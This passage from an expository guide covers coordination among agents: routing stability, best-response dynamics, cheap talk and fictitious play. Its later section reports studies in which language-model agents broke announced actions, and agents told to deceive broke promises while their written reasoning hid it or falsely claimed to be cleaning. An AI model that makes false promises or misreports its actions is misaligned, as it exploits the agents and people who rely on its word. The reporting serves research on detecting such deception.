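
The cycle then repeats. If network 1 acts first, it switches to 120. Network 2 then stays on 20, because 210 depends on the direct route that network 1 has given up, and both routes are stable. If network 2 acts first, they settle on 10 and 210. The first to act gets its preferred route here, whereas in the two-slot game the first to act gives way.

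A networking textbook from UCLouvain describes a similar pair of networks that could in theory exchange messages forever. In practice, one message arrives before the other and the routes converge, but operators can't easily predict which routes they will get.

### Four networks that can't settle

In BAD GADGET, a second example from Griffin and colleagues, better timing can't help because no set of routes is stable. The four networks have these preferences:

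- Network 1 prefers 130 to 10.
- Network 2 prefers 210 to 20.
- Network 3 prefers 3420 to 30.
- Network 4 prefers 420 to 430, and has no direct route.

In the following sequence, only one network moves at a time. Bold type marks the change.

| Move | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 3420 | 420 |
| 2 switches to its favourite | 10 | **210** | 3420 | 420 |
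| 4 loses its route through 2 | 10 | 210 | 3420 | **none** |
| 3 loses its route through 4 | 10 | 210 | **30** | none |
| 4 finds a route through 3 | 10 | 210 | 30 | **430** |
| 1 switches to its favourite | **130** | 210 | 30 | 430 |
| 2 loses its route through 1 | 130 | **20** | 30 | 430 |
| 4 switches to its favourite | 130 | 20 | 30 | **420** |
| 3 switches to its favourite | 130 | 20 | **3420** | 420 |
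| 1 loses its route through 3 | **10** | 20 | 3420 | 420 |

After nine moves, every network is back on its starting route. No other arrangement is stable either, because both of network 1's possible routes lead to a contradiction. If network 1 uses 10, network 2 uses 210, which rules out 420 and therefore 3420. Network 3 must then use 30, but in that case network 1 prefers 130. If network 1 uses 130, network 3 must be using 30, and network 2 must use 20. Network 4 then uses 420, so network 3 prefers 3420.

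If network 4 prefers 430 to 420 instead, the only stable outcome is 130, 20, 30 and 430. The networks can still fail to reach it. Suppose network 4 is on 420 and the others are on their stable routes. If all four act together, network 3 switches to 3420 and network 4 to 430. If all except network 1 then act, networks 3 and 4 switch back. If these two steps repeat forever, every network keeps getting turns, but they never reach the stable outcome.

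Griffin and colleagues also show that losing one link can destroy stability. If network 4 in BAD GADGET gets a direct route and prefers it to its other routes, the group has a stable outcome. If that link fails, the group becomes BAD GADGET again and has no stable outcome. Agents that settle in testing may therefore stop settling when one option disappears.

All these examples contain a *dispute wheel*, a circle of networks in which each prefers a route through the next one to a route of its own. In BAD GADGET, network 1 prefers to go through network 3, which prefers to go through network 2 (by way of network 4), which prefers to go through network 1. Griffin and colleagues proved that without a dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable outcome, and the networks reach it whatever the timing, even after links fail. Some groups with a dispute wheel also settle. Deciding whether a stable outcome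 exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### How a hierarchy restores convergence

A central registry could look for dispute wheels, but many network operators don't want to reveal their policies. Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, found conditions that each network can follow without knowing the others' policies. They rely on business relationships. A customer pays a provider for access to the rest of the internet, while two peers carry traffic between their customers free of charge. The conditions are:

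- No network is directly or indirectly its own provider.
- A network announces its own and its customers' routes to every neighbour, but announces routes from peers and providers only to its customers.
- A network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or provider.

Under these conditions, the networks converge from any starting routes and with any fair schedule. They still converge if networks or links are removed. Within each class of route, a network can rank its options in any order.

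The proof builds the stable outcome in two passes. In the first pass, networks act in order from customers up to providers. By the time a network acts, its customers have made their final choices or have no customer route to offer. The network takes its best customer route if it has one, and later announcements don't change that choice. In the second pass, the remaining networks act in order from providers down to customers, choosing among routes that are already fixed. Any fair schedule eventually gives each network a turn after the networks it depends on have stopped changing, so the networks settle in the same way without anyone enforcing the order.

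If destination 0 is a customer of networks 1 and 2, which are peers, DISAGREE breaks the last condition because each network prefers the route through its peer to the direct route to its customer. If both networks follow the condition, they prefer their direct routes and have no reason to move. Networks have a financial reason to comply, since they don't pay their customers to carry traffic. Gao and Rexford suggested that this might explain why the endless route changes that BGP allows hadn't yet happened on the internet.

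Jaggard and Ramachandran warn in *Robust Path-Vector Routing Despite Inconsistent Route Preferences* that misconfiguration or small changes in business relationships could bring instability back. The guarantee also requires each network to rank routes consistently, meaning that a new route never changes its choice between two old ones. They proved that for any selection rule that breaks this requirement, some group with just one network using that rule oscillates, even though all the others rank consistently. Language-model agents could cause the same problem if their choice between two options depends on which others are listed.

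### Checking every schedule

Agents may settle in every trial and still fail to settle later, under a rare schedule that the trials missed. *Best-Response Dynamics Out of Sync* (Engelberg, Fabrikant and colleagues, 2013) proves that no program can determine, for every game, whether such a schedule exists when messages can take arbitrarily long, even with only eleven agents. The number of unread messages has no limit, so the messages can serve as a computer's memory while the agents' best responses do the processing. Predicting whether the agents settle is then as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program halts on every input, which no general method can do.

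The problem becomes solvable if agents see one another's actions immediately. It is still PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size, and no known method solves every case quickly. Choosing the schedule at random doesn't make the problem any easier in the worst case.

Small groups are easier to check. Suppose five agents have three actions each and respond only to the latest joint action. There are 243 joint actions and 31 sets of agents that could act next, so a program has 7,533 combinations to examine. The program can then look for a cycle in which the joint action changes and every agent gets a turn.

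Engelberg and colleagues also found a fast way to check whether two agents will settle, even when messages are delayed. When best responses are unique, the check repeatedly deletes every action that is never a best response to the actions that remain. If this leaves one joint action, the agents settle under every fair schedule; otherwise, they can fail to settle. The same check works for any number of agents with two actions each.

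In the prisoner's dilemma, not confessing is never a best response, so the test leaves only mutual confession. In the two-slot game, each slot is a best response to itself, so the test eliminates neither, and under some schedule the agents fail to settle. The game with an evening slot also fails the test, although it has only one stable joint action.

### Letting fewer agents move

A designer who can't rule out bad schedules can change how agents decide to move. Researchers in *distributed constraint optimisation* have studied this for agents that share a goal but each control one part of the solution. *Asymmetric Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2014) presents two leading methods, the Distributed Stochastic Algorithm (DSA) and Maximum Gain Message (MGM).

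DSA makes agents move at random. *Distributed course allocation with asymmetric friendships* (2023) sets out the standard version, in which each agent starts with a random choice and sends it to its neighbours, meaning the agents whose choices affect its own. In each round, it then:

1. collects its neighbours' current choices;
2. works out whether another choice would be better;
3. switches with a fixed probability *p*, and otherwise keeps its current choice;
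4. sends its choice to its neighbours.

In the two-slot game, a mismatch ends when exactly one agent switches. If each agent switches with probability *p*, this has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) in each round. At *p* = 0.7, the default in the software library pyDCOP, this is 42%, so the agents need 2.4 rounds on average. They need two rounds at *p* = 0.5 and more than ten at either 0.95, where both usually switch, or 0.05, where usually neither does.

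Larger groups may need a lower probability of switching. If an agent and its five neighbours all want to switch, the chance that it alone switches is 0.2% at *p* = 0.7, but about 7% at *p* = 1/6. But a lower probability also slows down agents that could have moved safely.

MGM avoids these collisions by comparing gains. In each round, an agent:

1. exchanges current choices with its neighbours;
2. calculates the most it could gain by switching alone;
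3. exchanges this number with its neighbours;
4. switches only if its gain is positive and larger than any neighbour's, with a fixed order to break ties.

Suppose four agents in a row each choose one of two radio channels, and neighbours on the same channel interfere. All start on channel 1, which causes three conflicts. If they all switch at once, they still have three conflicts, now on channel 2. Under MGM, each middle agent could remove two conflicts by switching, and each end agent could remove one. If the tie goes to the second agent, it switches, leaving only the conflict between the third and fourth. The fourth agent then has the largest gain, so it switches, which removes the last conflict.

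Because neighbours never move at the same time, each switch has exactly the effect the agent calculated. When the two neighbours in every pair have the same costs, each move lowers the total cost, which acts as a potential function. Pearce, Maheswaran and Tambe (*DCOP Games for Multi-agent Coordination*, 2004) proved that solutions never get worse under a class of algorithms based on such local calculations.

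MGM is slower than DSA, partly because it needs two exchanges of messages per round instead of one. Agents that are not neighbours can move in the same round, but if everyone is everyone else's neighbour, only one agent moves per round. Ten agents that all need to switch then take at least ten rounds and twenty exchanges. MGM can also stop at a joint action that no single agent can improve, even if two agents could improve it together. According to *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (2016), DSA's randomness helps it escape from such points.

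Both methods can stall if messages are lost. In pyDCOP's version of DSA, each agent waits for all its neighbours' choices before deciding, so one lost message can leave it waiting forever. Neither method can create a resting point in a game that has none, such as the chasing game.

MGM also depends on agents reporting their gains truthfully, and selfish agents may have a reason to lie. When the two scheduling agents are mismatched, each would gain two points by giving way. If agent 1 falsely reports a gain of zero, MGM makes agent 2 switch to the morning, and agent 1 gets three points instead of two.

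## Judging whether a stated preference can be relied on

When an agent says it can't make the afternoon, or that it would gain nothing by giving way, its statement is what economists call *cheap talk*. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines this as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Such talk doesn't change the payoffs, but it can change what the listener does, and a misled listener may act in a way that hurts the speaker too. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, therefore reject both some economists' view that it is worthless and others' assumption that it leads people to an efficient equilibrium.

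Ignoring talk is always a consistent strategy for a listener. If agent 2 ignores every message, agent 1 may as well send random ones, which agent 2 is then right to ignore. Farrell and Rabin find this "babbling" equilibrium implausible for people who share a language. They think a sensible listener starts from a message's literal meaning and then asks why the speaker would want anyone to believe it.

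### Two tests for an announced plan

Farrell and Rabin give two tests for whether an announcement can be relied on. An announcement is *self-committing* if a speaker that expects to be believed does best by carrying it out. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

In the two-slot game, agent 1's announcement "I will book the morning" passes both tests. If agent 2 believes it and books the morning, agent 1 gets three by booking the morning too and zero by booking the afternoon. If agent 1 were planning to book the afternoon, it would do better if agent 2 expected the afternoon, so it would have no reason to say "morning".

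A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners each choose high or low effort. They get seven points each if both choose high and six each if both choose low. If they differ, the one who chose high gets five and the other gets eight. Each partner would like the other to choose high effort, but does better by choosing low, whatever the other does.

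Robert Aumann described a harder case in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. Each gets nine if both hunt stag and seven if both hunt rabbits. If they differ, the stag hunter gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets eight. When both make the same choice, neither gains by switching alone. The statement "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who is believed gets nine by following through and only eight by catching rabbits. But a hunter that plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, since it then gets eight instead of seven, so it has a reason to make the same statement.

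| Announcement | Payoff if the other goes along: keep word, break word | Payoff when planning to break word: other persuaded, not persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| "Morning", by agent 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 2 |
| "Stag" | 9, 8 | 8, 7 |
| "High effort" | 7, 8 | 8, 6 |

Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag gives neither hunter evidence of what the other will do. Farrell and Rabin accepted his logic but suspected that talk would help anyway. Charness tested this with students in Barcelona in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (1998), using three versions of the game. In each pair, one player sent a written message. When senders wrote the message before choosing their action, they almost always announced the equivalent of "stag", and both players then followed through in 90% of cases. Without messages, players chose it 35% of the time.

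When senders in Charness's experiment had to choose their action before sending a message, players chose "stag" only 52% of the time after a message announcing it, which was not statistically distinguishable from play without messages. Aumann's objection therefore seems to matter most when listeners know that the speaker has already decided. Messages did little in a prisoner's dilemma, where senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time but 90% of all choices were defections.

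### One speaker or two

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, tested messages in a game of the same type as the two-slot example. Players could announce their planned actions but were not bound by their announcements. Crawford (1998) reports the coordination rates in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*.

| Who sends a message | Pairs that coordinated |
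|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% |
| Both players, at the same time | 55% |
| One player | 95% |

Two speakers do worse than one because each tends to announce its own favourite. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side to avoid each other. Each announcement is credible by itself, but together they leave the players without an agreed action.

In Farrell's model of two-way talk, agents follow their announcements if these match, and otherwise play the mixed equilibrium, which gives each agent an average of 6/5 in the two-slot game. Suppose each agent announces its own favourite slot with probability *q*, and otherwise gives way by announcing the other's favourite. An agent that announces its own favourite averages 3(1 − *q*) + (6/5)*q*, because it gets 3 if the other gives way. An agent that gives way averages 2*q* + (6/5)(1 − *q*). The two averages are equal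 at *q* = 9/13. The announcements then match 43% of the time, and the agents meet 70% of the time, compared with 48% without talk. Further rounds of talk increase how often they meet, but not above 80%.

When only one agent speaks, it announces its favourite option and the other goes along with it. This is unfair to the listener, since the pairs that Cooper and colleagues studied almost always coordinated on the speaker's favourite. A designer could share this advantage between the agents by changing who speaks.

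In stag hunts, players coordinate better when both can send messages than when only one can. Crawford reports that pairs reached the best outcome 90% of the time with two-way messages, 53% with one-way messages and almost never without messages. The players agree on the best outcome, but each needs reassurance that the other will take the risk. The game in this experiment was milder than Aumann's because a rabbit hunter got the same payoff whatever the other player did. In a game closer to Aumann's, Charness notes, players who could both send messages announced the efficient action 81% of the time but took it only 42% of the time.

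A message can also come from outside the group. In another experiment that Crawford describes, publicly suggesting one of several equally good and fair equilibria raised coordination from 40% to 98%. When the suggested equilibrium was unfair, the rate was 16%.

These results don't mean that single speakers are generally honest. In eight games with one-way messages, people used the messages both to coordinate and to deceive (Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström, 2018, *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*).

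### How deference invites exaggeration

Agents that defer to one another need to know how much each has at stake, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. Suppose each scheduling agent states its stake on a scale from zero to ten, and the agent that states the higher number chooses the slot. Each agent's true stake, the difference between its payoffs for the two slots, is one. If agent 2 truthfully says one, agent 1 can get its preferred slot by saying two. Agent 2 then has a reason to say three, and so on until both say ten. They are then tied again, and an agent that really had ten points at stake would have no way to show it.

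An agent wants the other to believe it has a high stake whether or not it does, so its claim to have one isn't self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who wants the more demanding job whatever her ability. The employer learns nothing from her claim to have high ability, but could believe her if she would be miserable in a job that didn't match her ability.

Between these extremes, vague statements can be credible when exact ones aren't. Suppose agent 1 knows how long a meeting needs to be, with any length from 0 to 60 minutes equally likely, and agent 2 books the room. Agent 2 wants to book exactly the time needed, while agent 1 wants five minutes more. If agent 2 takes agent 1's number literally, agent 1 will add five minutes. If agent 2 subtracts five to correct for this, agent 1 will add ten.

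But agent 1 can honestly say "short" if the meeting needs less than 20 minutes and "long" otherwise. Agent 2 then books the middle of the range, 10 or 40 minutes. If the meeting needs exactly 20 minutes, agent 1 would like 25, which is equally far from both bookings. Agent 1 prefers the 10-minute booking if the meeting needs less time than that and the 40-minute booking if it needs more, so it has no reason to lie. This is a case of Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model. If agent 1 wanted at least 15 extra minutes, no message would be credible. Asking agents for a rough category may therefore yield more reliable information than asking for a precise score.

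### Payments and points

A payment can remove the reason to exaggerate. Suppose the agent that states the higher stake gets its slot but must pay the number the other agent stated. If agent 1's true stake is three and agent 2 says two, agent 1 wins by telling the truth and gains one point, and a higher claim would not change that. If agent 2 says four, agent 1 could win only by exaggerating, and it would then pay four for something worth three. Stating its true stake is therefore best for agent 1 whatever agent 2 says.

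The payment must go to a third party, because an agent that received it would have a reason to overstate its stake when it expected to lose. The stakes and payments must also be measured on the same scale.

This rule is a simple case of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which agents pay for the losses they impose on others. *Best-response auctions* (Nisan, Schapira and colleagues, 2011) showed that in several kinds of auction, bidders that repeatedly play best responses reach the VCG outcome. If all the others play best responses, a bidder can't do better by following a different rule.

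Instead of using money, a designer can give each agent a limited budget of points to spend across several decisions. An agent then can't claim the maximum every time, but it may still have a reason to misstate its preferences. Suppose each agent has ten points to divide between two meetings. Agent 1 values the meetings at six and four, and agent 2 values them at seven and three. If both bid honestly, agent 2 wins the first meeting and agent 1 the second, for a total value of 11. But if agent 1 expects agent 2's bids, it can bid eight and two, win the first meeting and gain six instead of four. The total then falls to nine. With only one decision and no other use for the points, both agents spend everything and tie.

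### When announcing true best responses is in an agent's interest

Some games reward honest announcements without payments. Suppose agents take turns announcing an action, each responding to the others' latest announcements, and carry out the last ones when nobody wants to change. *Best-Response Mechanisms* (2011), by the same researchers as the auction paper, identifies games in which an agent does best by always announcing its true best response, provided the others do the same. Ferraioli and Penna (2012), in *Imperfect best-response mechanisms*, set out the two conditions:

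- Repeatedly deleting actions that are never a best response leaves only one joint action, so the agents settle under any fair schedule.
- The game has a *clear outcome*. For each agent, there is an order of deletion in which, just before the agent first deletes one of its own actions, the final joint action is the best outcome left for it.

The second condition removes the incentive to mislead. The deletions made before an agent's own first deletion don't depend on what that agent does, so it can't restore the deleted actions by lying. Being honest already gets it the best of the remaining outcomes.

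The following game meets only the first condition. Agent 1 chooses the size of its job, and agent 2 chooses whether to lend agent 1 a server.

| | Agent 2: lend | Agent 2: don't lend |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: small job** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: large job** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose agent 1 chooses between a large job and a small one, and agent 2 chooses whether to make a loan. Agent 1's best response is always the large job, so honest agents settle on the large job and no loan, which gives agent 1 one point. But if agent 1 keeps announcing the small job, agent 2's best response is to lend, and agent 1 gets two points. So agents may have a reason to misstate their best responses even when they are certain to settle on a joint action.

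The two-slot game fails the first requirement, and an agent that insists on its favourite slot can make an honest partner give way. Internet routing meets both requirements under Gao and Rexford's conditions, so the networks settle on routes and have no incentive to depart from best responses.

Mistakes can undo both guarantees. Ferraioli and Penna describe a line of agents in which each prefers action 1 if everyone before it is playing 1, and action 0 otherwise. Without mistakes, they all settle on 1. But under some schedules, one agent's mistake spreads to later agents before that agent can correct it, and the group may rarely be at the equilibrium even if the chance of a mistake is exponentially small in the number of agents. One agent's accidental mistakes can also give another a reason to deliberately depart from best responses. Ferraioli and Penna show that playing best responses remains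 worthwhile if the equilibrium gives each agent a sufficiently higher payoff than the alternatives.

### What language models announce and what they do

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested how often language models keep their word. They put GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five that played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose its real action after seeing all the announcements. Comparing the three stages shows whether an agent that broke its word had planned to.

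How often agents broke their announcements varied widely between games. In groups where every agent used the same model, GPT broke 96.7% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, where the agents split a restaurant bill and each chooses a cheap or an expensive meal. It broke only 15.3% in Weakest Link, where the reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Claude broke none in Weakest Link but 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one agent must accept a lower payoff or all of them lose. Llama's rate ranged from 10.2% in a fishing game to 98.6% in El Farol, where going to a bar is worthwhile only if fewer than half the agents go.

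Incentives partly explain whether agents keep their announcements. In the Diner's Dilemma, a diner gains when the others order the cheap meal, whatever it orders itself, so it has a reason to falsely promise to do the same. In Weakest Link, an agent gains nothing by luring the others into more effort than it makes itself. But Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma in the opposite direction, by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. Its groups averaged 2.99 points, compared with 2.00 for the GPT groups, which ordered the expensive meal. Llama's orders were still predictable, because it nearly always did the opposite of what it announced.

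In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had privately planned more than 90% of the breaks, but GPT had planned only 4.5% of its breaks in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision. The later prompts also reminded each agent of its plan, which may have made it more likely to follow through.

Agents sometimes became more honest with experience. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6% in the second and 12–28% after that. GPT became less honest in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where the share of announcements it broke rose from 10% to above 30%. The share an agent breaks in the first round may therefore be a poor guide to later rounds.

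Mixed groups had a further problem, because Llama tended to act on what the others announced, while GPT and Claude didn't. One Llama agent dining with four GPT agents averaged 0.82 points to their 2.37, and with four Claude agents it averaged 0.02 to their 2.62. Llama did worse when it announced last, after seeing the others' announcements. When GPT and Claude played together, they began by falsely promising cheap meals. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing expensive ones, which made their announcements reliable but didn't change their payoffs. Newer versions of all three models may behave differently.

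### Talking after an accidental defection

In a repeated game, messages can also help agents recover from a misunderstanding. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had pairs of Gemma 3 12B agents play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with or without messages. Each chosen action had a 10% chance of being reversed, so an agent couldn't tell whether the other had defected on purpose.

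In one game without messages, two agents with no instructions to be kind or deceptive cooperated until one defected in round 6 to test the other. Each then responded to the other's last move, so one returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated, much like the two scheduling agents that keep swapping slots. By round 20, each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In a game with messages, a similar pair both defected for two rounds, then cooperated in the next round after one said it hoped they could cooperate from then on. Across all the games, messages raised such agents' chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 9% to 22%.

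Agents told to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1% for agents without such instructions and none for agents told to be benevolent. The deceptive agents' written reasoning gave no sign of which promises they would break. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity could distinguish the promises they would break from the sincere ones, although the comparison included only 25 sincere promises.

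In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can punish a liar by refusing to cooperate, but this is harder in a group that shares a resource. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tested groups of four in which each agent either harvested apples or cleaned up the pollution that stopped them growing. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones averaged 3.76 points per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the average for each of the others fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceptive agent often said it was cleaning when it was harvesting, and the others cleaned more. They couldn't exclude it from the benefits without hurting themselves.

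### When the message changes on the way

An agent can appear to break its word because software has altered its message or its action. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, using stag hunts. Each group consisted of copies of one of seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and the agents reported their choices in turn. For some agents, the program reversed the choice, wrote a false justification for the new one and carried it out.

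In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, the group succeeded in 97% of rounds when the program reversed one agent's choices, but in only 12% when it reversed four agents' choices. With four reversed, at least three agents had still originally chosen stag in 78% of rounds, so most of the drop in success came directly from the reversals. If all five agents choose stag and the program reverses four of those choices, only one stag hunter remains.

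The agents also seemed to respond to the false reports. Those that had seen only stag reports were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag than those that had seen none. But the program changed the reports and the actions together, so the experiment can't show how much damage false reports alone would do. Liu and colleagues recommend recording original choices, public reports and executed actions separately. Without the original choices, an observer might blame the agents for a software fault.

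### Checking an announcement

The first check is to compare an agent's past announcements with its later actions. The share of promises it kept isn't enough, as this invented log shows.

| Announcement | Booked the morning | Booked the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| "Morning" | 45 | 5 |
| "Afternoon" | 40 | 10 |

The agent booked the morning 90% of the time when it said "morning" and 80% of the time when it said "afternoon", so its announcements are of little help in predicting what it will do. The analyst should make a separate table for each game and each mix of models, and check whether the rates change over time.

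The second check is whether the agent has a reason to lie. An agent may have a good record only because it has had no such reason in the past. For each action the agent might be planning, the analyst can compare the agent's payoff if the listener acts on the announcement with its payoff if the listener ignores it. If the agent gains from being believed even when it plans to do something else, the listener needs stronger evidence, such as a commitment or a look at the agent's program.

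How reliable an agent has to be depends on what the listener would lose by wrongly trusting it. In Aumann's stag hunt, a listener that expects the other to hunt stag with probability *p* averages 9*p* from stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from rabbits, so stag is better only if *p* is above 7/8. In Charness's experiment, senders who wrote their message before choosing an action kept their word 94% of the time, so they were worth believing. If an agent keeps its word only 80% of the time, the listener does better on average to hunt rabbits.

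## When agents act on predictions of one another

An agent that can't rely on an announcement can try to predict what the other agent will do, either from its past actions or from its program. It then doesn't have to wait for a message. But the other agent may be predicting too, in which case each has to predict a choice that depends on its own.

### Predicting from past frequencies

The simplest method is *fictitious play*, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951. Each agent tracks how often the other has taken each action, treats those frequencies as fixed probabilities, and plays its best response to them.

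Suppose agent 2 has booked the morning in a share *p* of past rounds of the two-slot game. Agent 1 expects a payoff of 3*p* from the morning and 2(1 − *p*) from the afternoon, so it books the morning if *p* is above 2/5. Similarly, agent 2 books the morning if agent 1's share of mornings is above 3/5. In the following run, the agents act at the same time. Each starts with its favourite slot and also books it when both slots have the same expected payoff.

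| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's share of mornings so far | Agent 2's share of mornings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | morning | afternoon | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | afternoon | morning | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | morning | afternoon | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | afternoon | morning | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | morning | afternoon | 3/5 | 2/5 |

After round 5 both agents are indifferent, so they book their favourite slots again, the pattern repeats, and they never meet. They have always booked different slots, so the shares of rounds in which each has booked the morning add up to one. Therefore, whenever the morning looks better to agent 1, the afternoon looks better to agent 2.

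The shares approach 3/5 and 2/5, which are the probabilities in the mixed equilibrium. But the agents earn nothing, while independent randomising would give each an average of 6/5, so looking only at frequencies would wrongly suggest that they had reached equilibrium. If both agents booked the morning when indifferent, they would meet in round 6 and every round after that.

The convergence theorems for fictitious play are about frequencies in this sense. The frequencies approach equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, in games with a potential, and in games where repeatedly deleting dominated actions leaves only one joint action. They also approach it in nearly all two-player games where one player has only two actions. In the chasing game, for example, the share of mornings on which each agent picks a given slot approaches one half, even though the agents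 keep switching slots.

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which even the frequencies of the agents' choices never settle. Two agents each pick one of three channels, A, B or C, arranged in a circle. If they pick the same channel, both get nothing. Otherwise the agent one step behind gets two points and the other gets one. In the only equilibrium, both agents choose each channel a third of the time and average one point each.

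Suppose agent 1 starts on A and agent 2 on B. Agent 2 soon moves to C, to be one step behind agent 1. Agent 1 then moves to B, agent 2 to A, and so on round the circle. The more history an agent has, the longer it takes to notice that the other has moved. If agents stay put when indifferent, the first five joint actions last 1, 3, 9, 24 and 63 rounds, and each later one lasts about two and a half times as long as the one before. An observer who stopped after 100 rounds would have seen the same joint action in the last 63 and might reasonably think the agents had settled.

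### Learning the other agent's whole strategy

Fictitious play goes wrong because each agent assumes the other picks each action with a fixed probability, when the other is also learning. A more capable agent could try to learn the other's *strategy* for the repeated game, which is a plan for what to do after every possible history of play. The plan can stay fixed even when the agent's actions change from round to round, as in "alternate slots, but book the morning for three rounds if the other agent fails to turn up".

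*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies agents that start with beliefs about one another's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and choose the best strategy given those beliefs. It proves that such agents eventually predict future play accurately, and that their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In that equilibrium, the agents may repeat one joint action or follow a pattern such as taking turns.

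The proof requires each agent's starting beliefs to give some probability to everything that could happen under the strategies the agents actually use. The simplest way to meet this condition is for each agent to give some probability, however small, to the other agent's true strategy. Economists call this a *grain of truth*.

Suppose agent 1 assumes that agent 2 either always books the afternoon or alternates. If agent 2 instead books the morning every tenth round, agent 1 will soon rule out both possibilities, and it can't use Bayes' rule to work out what to believe next. The agents that use fictitious play and never meet also break the condition, because each believes that the other draws its slot at random with fixed odds. This belief gives zero probability to a five-round pattern that repeats forever.

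The grain-of-truth condition is demanding because agent 2's strategy depends on what agent 2 believes about agent 1. For agent 1's beliefs to contain a grain of truth, agent 1 must already have considered the strategy that agent 2's learning produces. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) gave another proof of the convergence result. They thought this proof cast doubt on the result's relevance because the agents start out agreeing on which events are possible. Nachbar (1997) showed that the condition can be contradictory if agents must also respond optimally after every history, including histories that never occur.

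### Why agents need to know one another's payoffs

Without such strong beliefs, a large class of rules can't guarantee that agents reach equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a rule *uncoupled* if an agent's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs and on what everyone is currently doing, but not on the others' payoffs. Fictitious play and best response are both uncoupled. The paper proves that if agents adjust the probabilities of their actions smoothly and continuously, no uncoupled rule reaches equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium. The proof doesn't assume that the agents are rational or trying to improve their payoffs.

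In one example, three agents each choose one of two slots. Agent 1 gets a point for choosing a different slot from agent 2, agent 2 for differing from agent 3, and agent 3 for differing from agent 1. Whatever they choose, at least one agent gets no point and would gain by switching, so no joint action is stable. The only equilibrium is for each agent to choose its slot by tossing a fair coin.

Suppose agent 3 gets 1.2 points instead of one when it has the morning and agent 1 has the afternoon. Agent 3 will randomise only if both slots give it the same average payoff, which requires agent 1 to book the morning with probability 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. The other two agents still choose each slot with equal probability. Agent 1's equilibrium probabilities have therefore changed even though its own payoffs have not.

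An uncoupled agent 1 can't distinguish these two games, because in both it has the same payoffs and sees the others tossing fair coins. If its rule works in the second game, the rule must keep it at 55% there, and so must also keep it at 55% in the first game, where it should return to 50%. The same argument applies to any other odds close to one half, and to agents 2 and 3, so no agent corrects its own drift. The equilibrium can attract nearby play only if the agents' effects on their own drift add up to a negative number, and here they add up to zero.

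Sharing preferences removes this obstacle. If agent 3 truthfully reports its payoffs, agent 1 can calculate that it should be at 55%. More generally, Hart and Mas-Colell point out that agents who know all the payoffs in a game with one equilibrium can move towards it from wherever they are. The calculation may be too slow in a large game, and false reports would lead to the wrong answer. If there are several equilibria, the agents must also agree on which one to approach.

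Some groups of agents can reach a Nash equilibrium without knowing one another's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules, under which an agent's adjustments don't depend on the others' payoffs, work in two-player games with opposed interests, two-player potential games and games that can be solved by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies. In the first two, an agent's own payoffs reveal a good deal about the other's. They also note that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria.

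Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), showed that agents can also find a pure equilibrium, where one exists, by experimenting at random and remembering only the last two rounds. Under one such rule, an agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between those two rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise it chooses at random. In the two-slot game, agents that follow this rule and start on a mismatch take ten rounds on average to settle on a match.

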